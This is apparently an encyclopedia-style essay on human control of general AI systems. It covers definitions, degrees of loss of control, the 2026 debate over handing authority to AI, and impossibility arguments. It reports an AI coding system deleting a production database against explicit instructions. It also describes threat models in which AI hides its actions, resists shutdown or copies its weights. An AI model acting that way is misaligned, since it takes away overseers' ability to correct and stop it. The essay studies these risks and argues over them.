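# Human control of AI systems that learn general skills, and what weak governance of them looks like

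## What "learning general skills" and "control" mean

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to see what an AI system does, set what it may do, and correct or stop it in time. Controlling ordinary software is mostly a matter of good engineering. Programmers specify what a program should do, test it against that specification and switch it off when it goes wrong. Control is harder with a general learner, an AI system that can learn new skills in many unrelated fields, not only the one its developers built it for. A general learner that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) counts DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies whose founders aimed to build it from the start.

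Worry about losing control of such machines is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener as early examples of people who voiced it. More recently, the worry has entered law and regulation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points to a California statute, Senate Bill 53, and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which both name loss of control as something developers must address. Yet "general" and "control" each have several meanings in this literature, and people who seem to disagree about whether control is possible are sometimes using the words differently.

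### Narrow programs and general learners

Aguirre uses chess programs to distinguish three things that people conflate when they call software predictable: its scope (the fields in which it works), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does there) and its results (the particular outputs). A chess program always picks from a list of legal moves that a person could write out, such as White's twenty at the start of a game. The best programs play moves that no grandmaster expects, but they do nothing except play chess. Narrow AI, which developers train for one task or a small family of tasks, can surprise people only in its results, whereas a general-purpose system can surprise them in all three. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and the model gained abilities its trainers had neither intended nor predicted, because predicting text from many fields well requires some of the skills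 that went into writing it.

People can do more than list the outputs of a very simple program. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that never changes. An engineer can verify its source code line by line, which he says makes it fully controllable, explainable and safe. Yampolskiy is otherwise pessimistic about control, so this exception suggests that the difficulty starts when programs are more complex or can change.

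A language model's possible outputs also form a finite list, since it writes strings of limited length from a fixed vocabulary, but the list is far too long to inspect. The effect of an output also depends on where it is used. A command that deletes files is harmless in a chat window but destructive when run in a terminal. This is why much of the concern is about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software.

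### Four definitions of generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to put generality into mathematics. Their informal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the formal version turns it into a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

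π is the agent, a rule that gives the next action based on everything observed and done so far. An environment, μ, is anything that sends back observations and rewards, from a coin-guessing game to chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Because K is in a negative exponent, each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. This weighting builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. Υ is the resulting score.

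Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it collects a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, takes the most promising action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random.

Several problems keep the score from being used in experiments. K is not computable, so it has to be approximated. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the score depends on which reference computer is used to measure program length, and that environments describable in 100 bits or fewer almost entirely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that changing the reference computer shifts K by no more than a constant. But K is an exponent in each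 environment's weight, so a shift of 20 bits changes that weight by a factor of a million.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that the field kept measuring skill at particular tasks, which developers can raise with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we reasonably infer that this person could learn other things. We can't infer the same about a machine whose designers built in its ability to play chess. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His formal version uses algorithmic information theory, but *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as a fraction, the speed at which a system acquires new skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. Legg and Hutter's formula has no such denominator,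 so unlike Chollet's definition, it doesn't penalize an agent for having the answers built in.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in Chollet's sense, but grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. For questions of control, it also matters that low efficiency doesn't guarantee safety. A system that needed an enormous amount of data to become good at breaking into computers is still good at breaking into them.

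*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a more practical approach. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a checklist of ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities divide up. They include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, and both storing and retrieving long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The checklist is easy to apply and shows where a system is weak, but a high total can hide a zero on one ability.

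Aguirre distrusts the phrase "human-level" because people differ enormously in what they can do, and an AI system may be far above them at arithmetic and below them at something else. He reads AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He reserves "full AGI" for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts and can also acquire new skills, a standard no single person would meet. Companies have used looser definitions. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and Aguirre cites leaked documents that reportedly defined it, for the purposes of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion in revenue.

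Of the four definitions, Aguirre's is the most useful for thinking about control because it explicitly includes autonomy. A system that answers questions and then waits could in principle do well on the Hendrycks checklist, but the same system with a terminal and a week to work would do much more between human checks. Chollet's definition also matters because it is the only one that addresses whether a system's future skills will be the same as the ones people have tested.

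### When the learning happens

People say an AI system "learns" in three different situations, and the differences matter for anyone supervising it. Most of the learning happens in training, when developers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a neural network, to improve its score on some task. They usually freeze the weights when training ends, so the model they then test is the same one they release.

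A model with frozen weights can still learn within a conversation. If a user explains the rules of a card game invented that morning, a capable model can play it because the rules are in its context, the text it can draw on while producing an answer. The weights don't change, so the model loses the skill when the context is gone. In March 2025, Aguirre counted this ability to learn new tasks during use as part of what makes a system general-purpose.

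The third kind of learning lasts, and it can happen in two ways. The system can store notes, files or past transcripts outside the model and read them again later, or the developer can let the weights keep changing after release. Deployed systems in late 2026 learn in the first two situations, and many products add stored notes, so they keep some of what they pick up. Public documentation does not make clear whether any leading developer sells a general model whose weights change continually as customers use it. Developers do update weights between versions, but that is further training, and they have a chance to test the model before the next release. Even without weight changes, however, an agent that can write instructions to itself and follow them a week later may behave differently from the agent that passed its tests.

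The best available measure of learning in unfamiliar settings is ARC-AGI-3, which descends from a test Chollet proposed in 2019. It places a system in small game-like worlds without instructions, and the system has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, the top AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. In September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

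On the same day, the foundation reported a second score for the same model, 99.9%. The gap comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, returns its actions to the game and controls how much of the past the model can see. The foundation obtained the lower score with its standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and treats that score as the one to use in comparisons. The higher score came with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. A large part of a model's apparent capacity to learn can therefore depend on how the harness handles its memory. A model's score in one harness may be a poor guide to its performance in another, and changing the harness is much cheaper than training a new model.

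Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to be hard for systems without flexible learning, rose from 0.50% to well over 50% in six months. The test is a set of small artificial worlds, so the skill could come from training on many similar games, as Chollet described. The foundation itself does not claim that Astra is AGI. Even so, plans should not assume that deployed systems cannot learn in settings their developers did not prepare them for.

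### What it takes to be in control

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) gives an engineering definition of control, in which system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about the states of the world that A wants. It also cautions that control in this sense does not guarantee safety, since people often want unsafe things.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find this too narrow. A schoolteacher can control a class without anything like the levers of a power station, and a farmer with a good harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to choose goals and change them later, and a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It also requires enough capacity, including speed,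 to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit those of the whole.

To apply the loop to an AI system, people must be able to see what the system is doing, predict what it will do next well enough to judge whether to step in, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it when correction fails. Each of these abilities can fail separately. For example, a company may have complete logs of an agent's actions but nobody who reads them until the morning, or it may have an off switch but not know when to use it. A general learner mainly makes prediction harder, because people who do not know what a system can do cannot know what to watch for.

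Control also varies in how literally a system takes its orders. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) renames the third kind "intention-based" control, which avoids confusion with alignment in the wider sense.

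Each step along this scale reduces the danger of literal obedience but increases dependence on the machine's judgement. Both works note that explicit control cannot be complete, because some orders, such as "disobey me", contradict themselves and no system can fully comply with them. At the other end, Yampolskiy says that the AI is in charge under delegated control, so this fourth kind is control in name only. He concludes that no point on the scale offers both safety and control, which others dispute. Either way, "the system follows instructions" is an incomplete description unless it also states how freely the system interprets them.

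### Control is not alignment

Alignment is the degree to which the goals a system pursues match those its developers intend. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. A system that robustly pursues what its developers want will let them steer it, but a system with the wrong goals may still be under control if the people running it restrict its access and monitor it closely enough. Much of the practical work on controlling AI relies on this second possibility, since it does not require anyone to know the system's actual goals.

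The first half of the claim holds only if the developers also intend the system to remain correctable, a property researchers call corrigibility. Yampolskiy's car serves the passenger's welfare by driving to the gym, but the passenger does not control it. Aguirre describes a similar spectrum, from "obedient" systems that are loyal to a particular user to "sovereign" ones that act on their own goals in the broad interest of humanity. A sovereign system could be well aligned with human welfare without being under any person's control. A system also has to be aligned with somebody, and if a model serves its developer perfectly, the public has only as much control over the model as it has over the developer.

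### Degrees of losing it

The two most carefully negotiated definitions of loss of control do not cover the same events. The EU Code of Practice defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues test both definitions against a real case, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. One can read the Code as covering the incident, since users plainly could not direct the system reliably. The Safety Report's 2025 definition excludes it, because the people involved regained control easily. Stix and colleagues also note that this definition left open whether a very expensive recovery would count. In the 2026 edition,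 Bengio and colleagues closed that gap by describing regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". This is the most useful definition because it distinguishes loss of control from ordinary malfunctions.

Loss of control can also be divided into active and passive loss. In active loss, an AI system gets around or opposes human oversight, for example by hiding what it does or preventing a shutdown. Passive loss happens without such resistance, as people hand over more and more decisions because competitors do so or because the AI's advice has been good. Eventually the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to review. A government office is moving toward passive loss if its staff approve whatever the model drafts because they no longer have the time or knowledge to check it. When the decisions concern the direction of society as a whole, the result is a handover, whether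 or not anyone chose it.

Most research concentrates on active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say it requires three factors: the system is capable of undermining control, it has a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Uuk and colleagues focus more narrowly on systems that seek resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. They judge that the evidence they reviewed supports no stronger description of loss of control than "weakly plausible". Passive loss has a smaller literature and no obvious laboratory test, but neither fact shows that it is less likely than active loss.

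Stix and colleagues propose grading cases by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They name three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, with human extinction as the standard example.

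To draw the lines, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They set the border between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion. That figure is $1 billion adjusted for inflation, from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much.

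The degrees are a helpful vocabulary, but the graph behind them is weaker than it looks. For lack of better information, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so both axes show the same measurement. A brief disaster and a slow one that nobody can stop would land on the same spot if they cost the same. The 12 scenarios also start at $30 billion, so none is a deviation, the only degree that covers incidents like the deleted database. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact and that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy.

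### Systems far below human level

Some authors tie loss of control to superintelligence, a system far beyond any human mind. Chin and colleagues reject this link because they define control as the ability to set goals and reach them. By that definition, disruption can make people lose control without any machine gaining it. A program with no plans and no understanding can feed a firm false inventory figures, so that managers base decisions on goods that don't exist. It can overwhelm the staff who are supposed to check its work, or act so fast that the damage is done before anyone can stop it. The coding system that wiped the database did not have to outwit its users, because it had permission to delete data.

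What such a system can do therefore depends heavily on what people connect it to. A system with modest abilities that controls part of a power grid might cause more trouble than a much more capable one that can only send text to a single reader. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about opportunity. They contrast a customer-service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing, which could create new computing resources for itself or copy its own weights elsewhere.

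Defining control so broadly invites the "crying wolf" that Stix and colleagues warn about, because the same term covers bad stock figures and human extinction. Chin and colleagues accept that, on their account, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. Distinguishing degrees of loss helps. Weak systems can already cause deviations, and with access to something important enough they could plausibly cause a bounded loss. Strict loss through active resistance would require a system that can evade oversight, carry out long plans and defeat attempts at recovery. Whether a particular system has all of those abilities is an empirical question, and the answer can change with the next model or, judging by the two Astra scores, with the next harness.

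## Whether humans should keep the final say

Even if engineers solved their part of the problem of controlling a general learner, people would still face the moral and political question of whether they should control it. If a machine made better decisions than people do, insisting on human control could do harm.

People can keep the final say without making every decision. A hospital that lets software set drug doses still has the final say if its doctors can overrule a dose or switch the software off. Handover goes much further. In the version Teslo (2026) describes in *Handing over humanity*, people would live in comfort under a godlike AI but no longer decide where their civilisation was going. Few people in the debate object to arrangements like the hospital's. The disagreement is about how much further to go, and a lot depends on whether people could later take back control.

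### The argument for human control

Nobody can yet verify what goals a general learner has. Developers can test its behaviour, but a system with bad goals might behave well in every situation they think to test. In September 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that human experts could not, or soon would not be able to, give robust assurances that the most capable systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things (reported in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI*, 2026). People need to be able to correct a system whose goals they can't check beforehand.

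This reasoning applies to decisions of every size, but if researchers learned to verify AI systems' goals, it would no longer apply to any system that passed. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, try to address that case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from the end of November 2026. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why losing control of a perfectly aligned system would be bad.

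The need for correction is greatest where a mistake would be permanent. As an invented example, suppose society hands a decision to an AI system that has a 5% chance of having bad goals. Society gains one unit of benefit a year for 50 years if the goals are good and loses 20 units a year if they are bad. If people notice the bad goals and take the decision back after a year, the expected result is a gain of 46.5 units (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 20). If they can never take it back, the same system produces an expected loss of 2.5 units (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 20 × 50).

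People can reverse the delegation of a decision to software even when the decision's outcome is permanent. If a hospital's software sets a fatal dose, the patient's death is permanent, but the hospital can withdraw the software the next day. Doctors make fatal mistakes too, so high stakes alone do not show that a person should decide. The argument from permanence applies mainly to delegations that people could not withdraw. Where they can easily take back control of a decision, the argument justifies monitoring and an off switch but little more.

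Another reason for human control is that self-government is valuable even when it leads to worse decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a post on X in November 2026, which Castro (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have long claimed that it decides faster and better than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." Ball makes a similar argument about individuals in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website with a note that the views are his own. A citizen does not lose standing because a neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that.

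Ball also argues from history that people built civilisation, so it is theirs to look after. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, The Harvard Salient's review of the lecture behind his essay, objects that he gives virtue and value no role and so cannot defend the human primacy he believes in. The objection works against the appeal to history, because having built something is a weak reason for running it forever. Ball grants that machines that have read nearly the whole written record are in some sense heirs to it too. But his point about the neighbour doesn't depend on history, and democracies already let people keep their votes however badly they use them.

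Self-government is a reason for people to make collective choices themselves, such as what the law should be or whether to go to war. It has little bearing on whether software should route parcels. It also raises the question of whether a majority may vote to hand these choices to an AI system permanently. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, and the same reasoning applies to a country. A parliament that puts an AI system in charge of the budget for four years leaves the next parliament free to undo the decision, but one that gives the budget away permanently also decides for every later voter.

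The argument also limits who may hold control. In the Salient's account, Ball would restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalize the industry, which the reviewer thinks would create a monopoly. Whether or not that is fair to Ball, control by a handful of executives or officials is not self-government, even though they are human.

Finally, people have power partly because others need them. Employers have to bargain with workers who can strike, and a government cannot easily use force against its citizens if its soldiers might refuse. If machines replaced these workers and soldiers, people might keep all their legal rights but lose much of their ability to defend them. They might also lack the leverage to take back decisions they had delegated to machines, even if every delegation were formally reversible.

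### The case for letting machines decide

Human control can also lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose 30,000 people a year die on a country's roads and good evidence shows automated cars would halve the number. Each year the country insists on human drivers, 15,000 more people die than necessary, many of them passengers and pedestrians who had no say in who was driving. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios, describes proponents of handing decisions to AI who use self-driving cars to make this point. They say people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same logic, if AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. Waiting also does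 irreversible harm, because people die during the delay.

The comparison is persuasive largely because almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and cars make so many similar trips that a real difference in safety shows up in the statistics. A regulator who finds a fault can also order the cars off the road. Where these conditions also hold for AI that reads scans or adjusts doses, the case for delegation is about as strong as it is for cars, even though a single mistake can kill.

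The case is much weaker without those conditions. People disagree about what a well-governed society is, and nobody can run thousands of trials of handing a society over to AI and compare the results. If a trial went badly, there might be no way to end it. Even with cars, going back is an option only if people keep learning to drive. If a generation stopped, a regulator could no longer take a faulty fleet off the road without stranding everyone who relied on it.

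The blogger Scott Alexander extends the argument to government. In a passage that Teslo quotes, he writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. If only results matter, his position is hard to reject, because a fully aligned system that knew more than people do should get better results for them.

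Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that the AI was benevolent. People might also wrongly conclude that it was, and permanently give the final say to the wrong system. Someone who accepts Amodei's comparison with autocracy would refuse to give the final say even to a benevolent AI. And a fully aligned AI might decline it if the people it served wanted to govern themselves.

### Handover that nobody chooses

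Some people expect a handover without wanting one. An unnamed man who builds AI at one of the big companies told Teslo that it was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was still better than everyone dying. One anonymous remark is little evidence of how common this attitude is, but Ball thinks it is very common. He calls it the "silent consensus", the belief that people will inevitably lose their primacy over world affairs, or at least that a robust alternative is very hard to imagine. Ball, who rejects this belief, says that some who hold it welcome the outcome and others dread it.

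To explain how the belief became so common, Ball imagines a company that can do almost everything without human labour. Its AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than competing firms whose human staff use AI. Human involvement now only slows the company down, so its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to stop intervening. Competition pushes other firms the same way. Once this has happened across the economy, people have given up their leading role in commerce, and the market may serve the demands of machines as much as the wants of people.

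Ball does not claim to know what would come next. People might live very well on the wealth the machines created, a few might hold extraordinary power over everyone else, or people might become less and less relevant. Any of this could happen without a machine rebelling or an owner wanting it, since each decision to delegate can make sense by itself. It could happen even if researchers solved alignment.

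The story holds only if people add nothing except delay. Firms have a reason to keep people involved if they remain better at some kinds of judgement, or if customers and courts insist on having a person to hold responsible. Shareholders can also give up management without giving up control. In large companies they already let others run the business, while keeping their claim on the profits and the power to replace the board. Ball's conclusion follows only if they lose that power too, at least in practice. That could happen if the business became so complex that no shareholder could tell whether it was still being run for their benefit.

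Caution also puts a firm at a disadvantage only when its rivals are free to be less cautious. A law that required human approval for certain decisions would put every firm it covered at the same disadvantage, though it wouldn't bind firms abroad. Countries face a similar problem with weapons. In a CBS discussion that Mills cites, Amodei argued that democracies might one day have to defend themselves with fully autonomous weapons if their enemies fielded them first. Unlike the argument about cars, this one doesn't require the machines to have better judgement than people.

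Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. Companies need employees, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When AI can do these jobs more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and the systems can drift away from what people want while elections and property rights stay formally in place.

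Drift in one system can speed up drift in the others. A company that earns its money from AI labour can spend some of it lobbying for laws that make further automation easier. A government funded by taxes on such companies, rather than on wages, has less reason to listen to voters. Voters then find it harder to use the government to restrain the companies. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence in this way, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a conspiracy by AI systems to take power.

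This argument is theoretical and does not measure how fast the mechanism works or how likely it is. Pensioners are a counterexample to its simplest version. Most do no paid work, yet they are powerful in many democracies, so votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live alongside millions of workers and taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves. No modern state has governed a population in which hardly anyone's work matters, so history does not show whether votes alone would be enough.

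People also need to understand what they are voting on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, because the systems that control the world will be far beyond human understanding. People could then still have a legal right to overrule a machine, but they would not know when to do so.

### The dispute of November 2026

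In November 2026, executives began arguing publicly about handing control to AI. Early in the month, Altman wrote on X that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress, The Tribune reported. He also opposed reducing people to tasks that AI systems consider worthy of reward. On 18 November he told the *New York Times* that control could pass to AI by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He said he and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea".

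Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the debate later that month, writing in a post that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). He believed a future with more human agency was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

Neither executive named Anthropic, but Mills reported on 25 November that their remarks were aimed at views held inside the company. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Readers cannot check this, and many other employees may disagree. Mills also describes a slide, several years old, that came to light in litigation. It described the future Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a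 box." This is a real document, but its age makes it weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe now.

Her best evidence is what Amodei has said on the record:

- In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.
- In November 2024 he suggested that AI systems could become the leaders of research projects and give orders to people.
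- His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He added that this could derive from human values.

Mills also reports that Amodei expects many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often advocated human control in public and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

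Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and he pointed to his essays and interviews in favour of democratic oversight. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without substantially changing what they were building. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic.

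Some critics did not believe Amodei's disavowal of handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls support for handover a reasonable inference from his writing and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. This estimate is weaker evidence than a survey, since Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay.

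Garrison Lovely makes a different complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, and nobody has voted on that. He also quotes Amodei on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Amodei liked the idea of input from representative governments but "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's refusal to trade legitimacy for efficiency. However, it shows a company keeping a decision from the public rather than people giving one to a machine.

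The public evidence does not show that Amodei wants AI to govern. Most of the remarks Mills collected are about particular kinds of work, and Amodei has repeatedly called for democratic control. His passage about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with his denial, since deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. But he offered it as one possibility, with a qualification. His denial also can't settle what Anthropic's employees think.

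### Governing a society and automating a task

In his reply, Amodei said that Mills had confused AI governing society, which Amodei rejects, with AI doing a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expects this kind of automation to save many lives, but would slow or stop it in some areas, for instance where it destroyed jobs faster than people could adapt. He would also be cautious about relying on AI for alignment research, because people may not be able to trust its work.

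The distinction lets someone accept the argument about self-driving cars without accepting Alexander's argument about government. A safer car is a better way to get somewhere, but its owner still chooses the destination.

Deciding who qualifies for a disability benefit is a borderline case. Software could do the whole task, but the decision is also an exercise of state power over a citizen. Here it matters more whether the applicant can appeal to a person with the authority and knowledge to reverse the decision.

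A larger problem is that automating enough tasks can take control away from people. Negotiating a contract, allocating a budget and planning a factory's output are all tasks. Ball's company automates all of them, and by the end its owners may have little say in what it does, although nobody decided that AI should govern anything. Sorting decisions one at a time into governance and tasks would not catch this. Someone would also have to track how many decisions people could still take back, and whether they had the skills and leverage to do it.

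Amodei gives writing software as an example of a task, but he comes close to this point when he warns that if AI systems built each new generation of models too autonomously, their capabilities could advance faster than people could control or adapt to. Anthropic said that Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, The Straits Times reported. The figure measures how much of the work the company has automated, but not how much of the code anyone there reads or who decides what the next model should be able to do.

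## The view that such systems cannot be controlled

Those who argue over who should have the final say assume that people could keep it if they wanted to. Roman Yampolskiy, Anthony Aguirre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, doubt that this would be possible once AI systems became much more capable than people. Their claims differ in strength, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

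Yampolskiy (2022) takes the strongest position in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that people can make advanced AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything less than complete safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He also places the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, since nobody has shown that the problem can be solved even in principle. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also work in easier cases. But even if nobody could control such a system, people might still be able to control one slightly better than a human expert.

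Aguirre is more guarded. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact." He chose "approaches" partly because the formal results are less thorough and less well vetted than those in pure mathematics. He also hopes someone might use totally different methods from today's to build a general intelligence with provable safety properties.

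MIRI's case rests on how developers build AI now. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes modern systems as "grown" by automated processes, so engineers can only patch bad behaviour by trial and error, with little insight into its cause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, adds that nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal. A scientific breakthrough could make MIRI's case out of date, whereas Yampolskiy's is meant to hold whatever researchers discover.

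Yampolskiy quotes a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had only ever meant the second, whereas Yampolskiy is trying to establish impossibility in the first sense.

### Why no program can detect all harm

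The best-known proof builds on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The prediction for this program would always be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

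Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turn this into a result about safety:

1. Assume there is a program, Harm, that always finishes and correctly reports whether running any program R on any input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that certainly harms someone.
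3. T cannot hurt anyone, because it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it reaches the second routine, and it reaches it only if T stops.
4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. "Yes" means that T stops on I, and "no" means that T runs forever.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

A perfect gatekeeper, which would run a program if and only if it was harmless, would need Harm, so it cannot exist either. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run and takes the state of the world as its input.

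The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the mathematics but points out that it concerns a checker for arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

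Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They say that formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They don't prove this, and it is the weakest step in their case. As CSER notes, people with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but this doesn't make them unpredictable in principle.

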